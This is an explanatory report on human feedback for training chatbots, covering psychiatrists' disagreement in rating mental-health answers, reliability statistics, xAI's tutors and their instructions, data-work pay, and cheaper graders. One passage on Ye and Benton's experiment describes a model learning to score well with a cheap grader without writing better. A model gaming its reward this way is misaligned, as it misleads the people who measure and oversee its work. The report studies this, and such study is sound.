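Lay readers' ratings of a single passage may also be a poor predictor of how much they will enjoy a model's writing over time. A phrase that seems vivid in one passage can become tiresome by the hundredth, as many ChatGPT users found with "delve". Trained writers have probably read more model-written prose and may have tired of it sooner. Developers could test this by having general readers use each model for a month before choosing between them.

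Medicine needs both kinds of rater, for different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians, who rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, saw clear differences and gave ChatGPT the best marks for accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople, who rated qualities such as trust and ease of understanding, rated all three models favourably. These ten young, mostly European volunteers are too few to represent patients. But they tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, so a developer that relied only on physicians might train a model to give correct advice that patients can't understand.

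Users are the best judges of whether they understood an answer, enjoyed it or felt heard. They are less able to judge a dose of medicine, or an answer whose effects appear only weeks later. A person seeking emotional support knows whether a chatbot's reply was comforting, but may not notice that it accepted a doubtful story about a friend. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring comfort and endorsement separately, with users rating their experience and clinically informed rubrics covering the rest. The two AI judges in that study agreed with the trained raters' average endorsement scores at 0.63 and 0.65, so a developer could check an AI judge against a small set of expert ratings and then use it to score the remaining answers.

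## Three psychiatrists who could not agree

A small set of expert ratings is a useful standard only if other experts would have given similar ones. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this for mental health, where a bad answer can do serious harm. They had three certified psychiatrists score the same chatbot answers, then interviewed them about their reasons.

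### 360 answers, eight scores each

The researchers wrote messages that a chatbot might receive from people with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction or ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. In one message, someone has been drinking more often, the hangovers are affecting their work, and their wife wants them to cut back. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

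The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. A rubric described all five levels of each factor. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

The table gives the intraclass correlation for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha, and the average score from each psychiatrist.

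| Factor | Correlation | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
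| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The researchers followed guidelines that rate a correlation below 0.40 as poor, and every factor fell well below that. The correlation for all the factors together was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and says when to see a professional. A's average was 1.69 points higher than C's. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low, but this doesn't mean the raters ranked the answers in opposite orders. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, because two scores for the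 same answer would always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set would differ only half the time. The actual scores were somewhat like this, as C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

The amount of disagreement also depended on the subject. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores lay, on average, from their mean. The distance was 0.46 points for ADHD, about what results when two raters give a 4 and one gives a 3. It was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.60 for suicidal thoughts. They describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although their table puts hallucinations very slightly above suicide. They suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be with someone in danger. But the gap between suicide and ADHD is only about 0.14 points,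 and the psychiatrists disagreed considerably about every subject.

### Three outlooks

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally rated safe answers well even if they offered little help. B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and eventually seek treatment, so a safe answer could still fail if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat".

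C emphasized culture, saying an answer that works in one community may be completely wrong in another. A chatbot can't see how isolated its users are or what help they can get, so C wanted it to state its limits outright. C gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

Suppose a chatbot replies to the message about drinking by saying that the hangovers and the trouble at work sound exhausting. It suggests writing down each drink for a week and seeing a doctor before cutting down sharply. It does not mention that it is an AI.

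A would find nothing dangerous in this reply and would probably give it a 4 for boundaries, because it recommends seeing a doctor and doesn't claim to come from one. B would ask whether the user is likely to make the appointment, and might give it a 4 for empathy because of the sympathetic opening and a 4 for practical next steps because the first step is easy. C would probably give it a 2 for boundaries, however kind it was, and might object that it assumes the user has a doctor.

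The reply about drinking partly fits two levels of the rubric for boundaries. Level 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 describes one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. The reply has no disclaimer, but it doesn't overstep and it recommends a doctor. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement about boundaries to a conflict of values, but some of it may come from this gap in the rubric. Scoring disclaimers and referrals separately would have shown how much disagreement remained.

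The three outlooks also match the scores less closely than the paper suggests. C was strict about boundaries and empathy but not about harm. On the two harm factors, a 5 means no foreseeable harm or no chance of it, so C, who scored highest, considered the answers the safest, and B, who scored lowest, considered them the most dangerous. The paper presents C's high scores as a sign of greater concern about harm, the opposite of what they mean under the rubric.

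Each outlook is based on one psychiatrist's explanation of past scores. None of the three scored the same answer twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. All three trained in the United States. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether experts agree with each other more or less than lay people do.

### What happens if a developer hires one expert

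A second reply to the same message might begin by saying that it comes from an AI and not a professional, then list ways to find help with or without a regular doctor, but show less sympathy. B would tend to prefer the warmer reply and C the more explicit one. Suppose each makes that choice four times out of five, and each expert's choices are used to train a different company's model. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either reply, the tuned model would practically always give the one its expert preferred. The first company's users would get sympathy but hardly ever a disclaimer, and the second's would nearly always get the disclaimer, though both companies could truthfully say that a certified psychiatrist had guided the training.

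With only one expert, the developer also has no disagreement to measure. It could easily mistake a contested choice for the accepted clinical standard.

If a developer used the study's own answers, C's scores for boundaries would produce few preference pairs. C gave 92% of the answers the same score, so two answers picked at random would tie about 85% of the time. C's views on disclaimers would have little influence unless more of the candidate answers contained one.

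Different outlooks suit different users. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may stop people from relying too heavily on a chatbot but put off those who can't easily get other support. Looser boundaries may keep people talking but blur the chatbot's role. The developer of a crisis service could reasonably choose clinicians whose outlook fits that setting. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user may be casually curious or in acute danger.

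### Would more raters help?

Three raters are very few, and the usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. It treats each score as the answer's true score plus a deviation that depends on the rater. Averaging k raters leaves the true score unchanged and divides the variance of the deviations by k. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average is

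R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For ten raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.20, the formula gives 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. The table shows the results for the study's lowest and highest correlations and one in between.

| Raters averaged | Boundaries (0.087) | Typical factor (0.20) | Active listening (0.295) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
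| 25 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Ten psychiatrists would be enough for a fairly reliable average on most of the factors, while boundaries would need about 25.

In a Japanese study, a larger panel was much more reliable than its individual raters. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts, who had not practised together, rate 18 conversations in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. On four of the five scales (empathy, partnership, encouraging the client to talk about change, and overall quality), reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single rater, about the same as for the psychiatrists, and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the whole panel.

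These panel figures are somewhat too high for the averages the study used, because they match the formula for 15 raters and only eight to ten experts rated each conversation. With nine raters, the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76, which is still a large improvement. The averages also showed that GPT-4-turbo was a better counsellor with detailed instructions than with minimal ones, by 0.8 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

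The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor responded when clients argued against changing. Its single-rater reliability was 0.03, and the panel's was only 0.30. The simulated clients were so compliant that the experts had little to judge, and adding more raters can't fix that.

### What the average represents

A high figure for a panel means that another panel recruited in the same way would give similar average scores, but those scores could still be wrong. If seven of ten clinicians share A's outlook, the average will be stable and close to A's view, and a different mix would produce a different stable average.

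Consistent scores can still be systematically higher or lower than the experts'. Kiuchi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate each conversation three times. Its empathy scores changed little between runs but averaged about a point higher than the experts'.

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging because the result may not match any coherent clinical approach. For example, if A gives the reply about drinking a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive answer. The reply has no disclaimer and is not over-directive, so a 3 does not describe it.

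This matters more if the experts' demands conflict. All three psychiatrists might rank the same reply first if it is safe, warm and explicit about coming from an AI. But when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, one clinician may want the chatbot to give a crisis number at once, while another may want it to find out more first so that the person doesn't leave. Averaging their ratings could then favour a reply that rushes through both. Adding more clinicians would make the developer more confident in that result, but it wouldn't make the reply better care.

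Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating reliability for each factor and averaging the experts' ratings only where it is adequate. For the other factors, experts would state their clinical outlook before they start, and the developer would keep their ratings separate and use training methods that learn from all of them. Answers the experts disagree on would get human review or make the chatbot more cautious.

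Another option is to train only on what experts agree about. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir et al., 2026) did this with a scale that supervisors use to assess cognitive behavioural therapists. Two licensed practitioners rated 11 skills in simulated sessions. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.72 for pacing to 0.23 for guided discovery, in which the therapist's questions help patients reach their own conclusions. The researchers left out guided discovery and the use of specific therapy techniques, and trained a small model using an AI judge's scores for the other nine skills as the reward. Experts' average score for the model rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1.

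Moderate agreement among experts was evidently enough to train a much better model. But the experts agreed more on pacing and homework than on some of the central skills of therapy. If a developer drops every quality that experts disagree on, its chatbot may learn only the routine parts of therapy.

### Why OpenAI's clinicians seem to agree more

OpenAI's figures for its own clinicians look much better. Its HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by physicians (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met specific criteria, to check its automatic grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other between 55% and 75% of the time. In its own analysis of 60,896 of these judgments, physicians disagreed in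 22.5% of cases.

OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners for its work on sensitive conversations in October 2025. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of existing answers and advised the company. Experts who judged whether answers were desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

Much of the contrast with the three psychiatrists comes from how the studies measure agreement. OpenAI's percentages include agreement by chance. In HealthBench, physicians judged that answers met the criteria 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for chance agreement turns 77.5% into roughly 0.36, not far above the psychiatrists' 0.27.

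The same correction for chance agreement can't be made for OpenAI's figures without knowing the share of undesirable answers, which its post does not give. If half the answers were undesirable, agreement of 71% to 77% would become 0.42 to 0.54 after the correction. If only a fifth were, it would become 0.09 to 0.28.

A yes-or-no verdict is also easier to agree on than a five-point score. Two psychiatrists who give an answer a 4 and a 5 disagree on the scale, but both would call the answer desirable. Each HealthBench criterion covers one specific thing, so a physician's general outlook has less room to affect the verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the rest was specific to the case, and could include random error and clinicians' different reactions to a particular answer.

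The choice of answers matters too, because an intraclass correlation falls when the answers are alike. Suppose disagreement between raters contributes a variance of 0.4 and differences between answers contribute 0.1. The correlation is then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20. If a researcher adds enough terrible answers to raise the variance between answers to 0.6, the correlation becomes 0.60, although the raters disagree as much as before. The psychiatrists' average scores for harm were all close to 4 or above, so the four models probably produced few dangerous answers for them to distinguish from the rest.

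*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives an extreme example. Four raters judged how far chatbots recognized that a user was becoming delusional, and their intraclass correlation was 0.82 across all the models. For four models that never showed any recognition, alpha fell slightly below zero, even though the raters agreed most on these models.

Physicians also disagreed more when they lacked information. In HealthBench, they split on 28% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13% of cases where the medical question itself had no settled answer, about the same as for cases with no uncertainty. Psychiatrist B similarly said that each rater has to imagine who is receiving the answer and may picture a different person. Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement might therefore disappear if every message came with a short description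 of the user.

### Settling the outlook in the rubric

Clinicians can agree closely even about suicide if their instructions are detailed enough. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They trained together first and received feedback as they worked. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three raters gave the same verdict 75% of the time.

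The people who wrote the rubric had already settled some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists, so the clinicians using it did not have to. For example, it classes a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, which is stricter than A's standard and milder than C's. In Coyne's terms, the raters were extending the rubric writers' judgment. Those writers had consulted outside clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, so the rubric reflected more than one expert's views. But all six raters worked for the company that developed it, and clinicians elsewhere might apply it differently.

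The clinicians' most common remaining disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single harmful item put a conversation in the worst category, so two clinicians could agree on nearly every item and still reach opposite verdicts.

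## What professional raters cost and who instructs them

The three psychiatrists disagreed partly because the rubric left them free to follow their own outlooks. Commercial employers settle many such matters in their instructions to raters, and they also decide how long a rater can spend on an answer and how secure the job is. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is an unusually visible example because it does much of this work in-house and journalists have reported what it told its raters.

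### xAI's tutors

xAI calls its raters AI tutors. They label Grok's outputs and also write and record material for it. Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* put their number at about 1,500 employees and contractors in September 2025. In an early advertisement for generalist tutors, xAI offered $35 to $65 an hour, with medical insurance for full-time staff in some countries. New tutors kept Pacific hours for two weeks of training, then worked from 9:00 to 5:30 in their own time zone, so an in-house tutor could live far from the company's offices.

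On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025, xAI told at least 500 of its AI tutors by email that it was cutting its generalist team. xAI would pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November but shut them out of its systems at once, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Business Insider broke the story after seeing internal messages. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reports that xAI responded to a request for comment by pointing to a post on X about hiring. In that post, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reproduces, xAI promised to "immediately surge" its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine.

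Specialists could earn more. xAI's *Statistics Tutor* advertisement listed a range of $45 to $100 an hour. In March 2026, the company was looking for bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI also recruited accountants, scientists and comedians, but had paused this hiring by early June. The article contrasts xAI's approach with that of rivals that rely heavily on contractors from other firms. The Grok training team still had hundreds of experts when it got a new head a few days later, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

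xAI has also looked for expertise among its other staff. It offered employees $420 for their tax returns as training data and had not paid two months later, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). In August 2026, Musk told employees of SpaceX, which had bought xAI, that Grok would learn from their work too, as Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* reported.

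xAI changed its models and their instructions during the same months that it replaced generalists with specialists. Without those other changes, the switch would have been a good test of the effect of expertise, because the employer stayed the same. Apparently nobody has compared versions of Grok that differ only in who rated their answers.

### What xAI told its tutors to look for

In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, the AI accountability researcher Aaron Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI instructed tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. It also credits Business Insider, so the two articles are not independent sources.

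According to Snoswell, xAI's onboarding documents also told tutors that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. These rules sound neutral, but the second has no effect until someone decides which debates it covers. A tutor who sees merit on both sides of an argument about taxes would apply it differently from one who doesn't, unless a supervisor settles the question.

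Grok's answers moved to the right in 2025, but the best-known measurement of this shift mainly reflects what xAI told the model directly and is little evidence of what its tutors taught it. *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters recreated older versions of Grok by applying its past system prompts, the text a model receives before every conversation. In one change to the prompt, xAI told Grok to assume that some media information is biased, Fortune (2025) reported.

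Changes in xAI's rules on sexual material show more clearly how instructions alter training data. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (2026) that xAI originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 the rule had changed. One person who worked with the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine, and another said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. The new rule let in a category of examples that tutors had previously left out, but xAI loosened other safeguards at the same time, so the rule can't account for all of Grok's later behaviour.

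A political instruction can also affect the outcome even if most raters ignore it. Suppose 60% of a group prefer answer A to answer B, and their employer tells them to reject A. If one in five obeys and the rest follow their own preferences, the share who choose A falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model's share of A falls from 98% to 31%.

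In another group, 80% might prefer A. If 40% of them followed the instructions, 48% of the group (0.6 × 80%) would still choose A, and the resulting model would be the same. If everyone followed the instructions, the two groups would produce identical ratings, and a developer would gain nothing politically by replacing one with the other. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore shift a model's values whether the raters are in-house or outsourced, local or foreign. OpenAI's early screening of contractors for agreement with its researchers had a similar effect.

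Snoswell argues that every major AI system reflects its creator's outlook and that developers differ mainly in how openly they show it. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can test what a change in wording does. If developers also published their instructions to raters, outsiders could test those by giving two versions to similar groups of people and comparing their choices.

### The market for professional judgment

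Most other developers buy professional judgments through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature from 凤凰网, describes this market through interviews with more than 30 workers. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform for engineers and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Surge advertises lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court, and Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Recruiters have also looked for chefs, private detectives and an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

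Demand for professionals grew because developers can test code automatically but not a financial analysis or an advertisement. The companies therefore pay professionals to write rubrics. For a single prompt, one person may list the criteria and write an exemplary answer, and others then review the list or use it to score a chatbot's response. Customers often want only "stumpers", tasks that current models fail, and these take time to find.

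In larger projects, a team of professionals acts out a business. For example, one team wrote the documents of an invented mining company considering a move into data centres, and another team used them to set problems that a model could not solve. People in such jobs do more than compare answers. A lawyer who picks the better of two answers contributes one preference pair, but a lawyer who writes a rubric for a prompt may influence thousands of scores, because an AI judge can apply it to every answer a model produces to that prompt.

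Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45 an hour. By comparison, xAI's 1,500 tutors would have cost $3 million a week if they had all worked 40 hours a week at $50 an hour.

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Data work in the United States (median in a survey) | $15 |
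| Generalist tutor at xAI | $35–65 |
| Copywriting, in an advertisement leading to Mercor | from $45 |
| Tutor for Grok's behaviour and truthfulness | $50–70 |
| Statistics tutor at xAI | $45–100 |

The survey figure comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The range for the behaviour tutor comes from an xAI advertisement, which offered no benefits to part-time staff. The advertised ranges show what a professional might earn per hour, but not how many hours the company will provide.

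Katya, a former journalist interviewed for 凤凰网 under a pseudonym, joined a Mercor project with hundreds of people who wrote prompts, model answers and rubrics. The project stopped after two days, and a manager later announced that it had been cancelled. A later, almost identical project paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find prompts that the model failed. Nearly all the workers interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter deadlines and lower pay.

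Workers usually don't know whose model they are training. Managers refer only to "the client", projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers to reveal a client's identity even to colleagues. This must make it harder for raters to learn what a developer wants. OpenAI's summarization labelers could ask its researchers about a difficult case, while Mercor's contractors have to rely on a rubric and a manager. In one project, Katya judged the tone of conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She could presumably judge their grammar, but nothing in her account suggests she knew what tone they would expect.

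Pressure can also undermine the expertise that developers are paying for. Software called Insightful tracked everything the contractors did on their computers. A television writer turned it off while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over its time limit. A retail specialist's limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question that those models could not answer. The data companies forbid such use of AI because they sell human knowledge, but developers may still pay a professional's rate for another model's work.

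### Pay and conditions in the United States and Kenya

Some workers in the United States earn far less than these professional rates. AWU-CWA, a union that includes Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

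Unpaid waiting lowers raters' real hourly pay. About two thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A rater who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

The work may also suffer, since 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Of those with an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The respondents may not be typical, because people with complaints have more reason to answer a union's survey, but at least some raters in the United States work under these conditions.

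The best-known pay figures from Kenya are older and are for labeling toxic text rather than choosing between chatbot answers. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers at the outsourcing firm Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Their labels helped train a filter for toxic text. The four workers *Time* interviewed said they were mentally scarred by what they read.

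The American median is 7 to 11 times these wages, although the Kenyan figures are after tax and living costs in Kenya are lower. The difference in cost to a developer can be much smaller. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, several times what the workers received.

In-house workers, like outsourced labelers abroad, can be exposed to disturbing material, so moving this work to the United States or bringing it in-house does not by itself protect the people who do it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in 2025 xAI asked its in-house team to sign a waiver accepting that the content they worked with might be traumatizing.

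### Nine lay raters or one expert

A developer with a limited budget can pay one expert or let several lay raters vote. Suppose each pair of answers has a correct choice, which a lay rater finds 70% of the time and an expert 90% of the time. If the lay raters err independently, the chance that a majority of nine is right is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

(number of ways to pick k of 9 raters) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ

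This comes to 90.1%, so nine lay raters match the expert. If everyone works equally fast, a batch that takes an hour costs $135 with nine lay raters at $15 an hour each, and $90 with one expert at $90 an hour. The lay raters would be cheaper if each cost less than $10 an hour, or if the expert took more than one and a half times as long as they did.

The calculation depends heavily on raters making mistakes independently. On a fifth of the pairs, most lay raters might make the same mistake, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more confident. If each lay rater is right 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the others, the average is still 70% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%), but voting works much less well.

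| Raters | Cost of the batch | Errors independent | A fifth of pairs misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lay | $15 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 lay | $45 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 lay | $75 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 lay | $135 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 lay | $375 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 expert | $90 | 90% | 90% |

With enough votes, the majority of lay raters is right about nearly all of the ordinary pairs and wrong about nearly all of the misleading ones, so accuracy stays at about 80% however many raters the developer hires. Cheaper labour reduces the cost of reaching that accuracy but doesn't improve it. Tuning then exaggerates the majority's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

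Dividing the work is the cheapest good solution. If the developer knew which pairs were misleading, it could send those to the expert for $18 and get three lay votes on each of the rest for $36. This would get 90% of the pairs right for $54, the same accuracy as having the expert label every pair, at three fifths of the cost. Getting five lay votes instead of three would raise the total to $78 and the accuracy to 93%.

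Disagreement among lay raters is a poor guide to which pairs are misleading. Two lay raters agree on 68% of ordinary pairs and 58% of misleading ones, a difference that is hard to see with a few votes per pair. The subject of the question may be a better guide. For example, a developer could send every question about drug doses to a pharmacist without first collecting lay votes.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

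Removing ratings that carry no information also gets more out of a given budget. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer with no opinion behind it. Other contradictions came from real but conflicting considerations, as when one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model both 87 and 54.

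In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the pool stricter.

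Someone who considers nearly everything extremely harmful and scores it close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore select severe raters as well as careful ones, so the stricter verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues write that whether such filtering improves reward models is still an open question.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in raters' consistency, so a developer could not have avoided inconsistency by recruiting a different kind of person. Developers have to measure consistency by repeating some items. If one item in ten is a repeat, the $135 batch costs about $150.

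Repeats also don't reveal when raters are applying different criteria. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both can be consistent. Psychiatrist C, who wanted every answer to mention that it came from an AI, might have passed such a consistency test easily.

### Strain that many raters share

Even a careful, consistent rater may judge differently at the end of a distressing shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress might change which answers raters favor, perhaps leading them to reward immediate and intense emotional validation. The paper proposes a way to test this but has no results yet.

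The hypothesis matters for the vote arithmetic because working conditions affect many raters at once. In the proposed model, the recorded preference is an average over the states raters were in when they chose. Suppose people prefer a strongly validating answer 45% of the time when rested and 60% of the time when under strain, and half of all ratings come from people under strain. The recorded preference is then 52.5%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make the estimate of that figure more precise. If β = 0.1 and the model is equally likely to give either answer before tuning, it would give the validating answer 12% of the time after tuning on rested raters and 73% of the time after tuning on the mixed ratings.

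Shared conditions can also make a large dataset less informative than it looks. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, n ratings are about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, ratings from 100 people are about as informative as 17 independent ratings. High agreement would not reveal the problem, since raters under the same pressure may agree with each other more.

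Most public evidence of psychological strain in this field comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. They suggest that strain could affect preference data if workers move from distressing tasks to preference ranking, or if the conversations they rank are themselves distressing.

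Their audit can start with publicly available models, but a model's style has many possible causes, including its instructions. An experiment with raters would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign people to label either neutral or mildly upsetting text for an hour, then have everyone compare the same answers. A second experiment could vary deadlines to test whether the pressure that Mercor's contractors describe changes which answers raters choose.

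### Making expert feedback go further

When only a few people can judge an answer well, a developer can also try to teach their judgment to a cheaper grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on short stories written by the small model Qwen3-8B and on plans for AI safety experiments written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In both cases, the grader was another copy of the model being trained.

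Training runs in rounds. The model trains on the cheap grader's scores, which improves its writing for a while. Eventually it learns to score well without writing better, and the expert's scores level off or fall. The researchers then collect new written comments from the expert and use them to correct the grader, either by rewriting its instructions, for example by adding a rubric, or by training it to reproduce the expert's comments and scores. Training then resumes with the corrected grader.

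The comparison model was trained on the expert's scores throughout, which required on the order of 100,000 judgments. The last column shows how much of that model's improvement each method achieved.

| Task | How the grader learned | Expert judgments needed | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | New instructions | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Stories | Further training | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
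| Stories | Further training | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Research plans | New instructions | 30 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Research plans | Further training | 10 times fewer | 100% |

If the full method needed 150,000 judgments and each took a $90-an-hour expert 15 minutes, it would cost about $3.4 million. Cutting the number of judgments by a factor of 20 would reduce the cost to about $170,000 and keep four fifths of the improvement.

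The results for rubrics are less encouraging for the companies that sell them. With no correction, the cheap grader achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on research plans. Adding a rubric improved the result for stories but not for research plans, and writing a separate rubric for each prompt brought little or no gain. The rubrics were written automatically from a few comments each, so a professional who spends hours on one might do better. Graders trained on the expert's full comments were much more robust than those trained on scores alone, so developers should probably keep their experts' written reasons.

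The experiment's main weakness is that its "expert" was a stronger Claude model. When that model graded the same story more than once, its scores typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. Human experts are less consistent, and a grader trained on comments from both psychiatrists B and C would have to reconcile their demands or learn which one to imitate. The choice of expert also matters more with this method because it gets more use out of each expert's judgment.

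### Which tasks justify which raters

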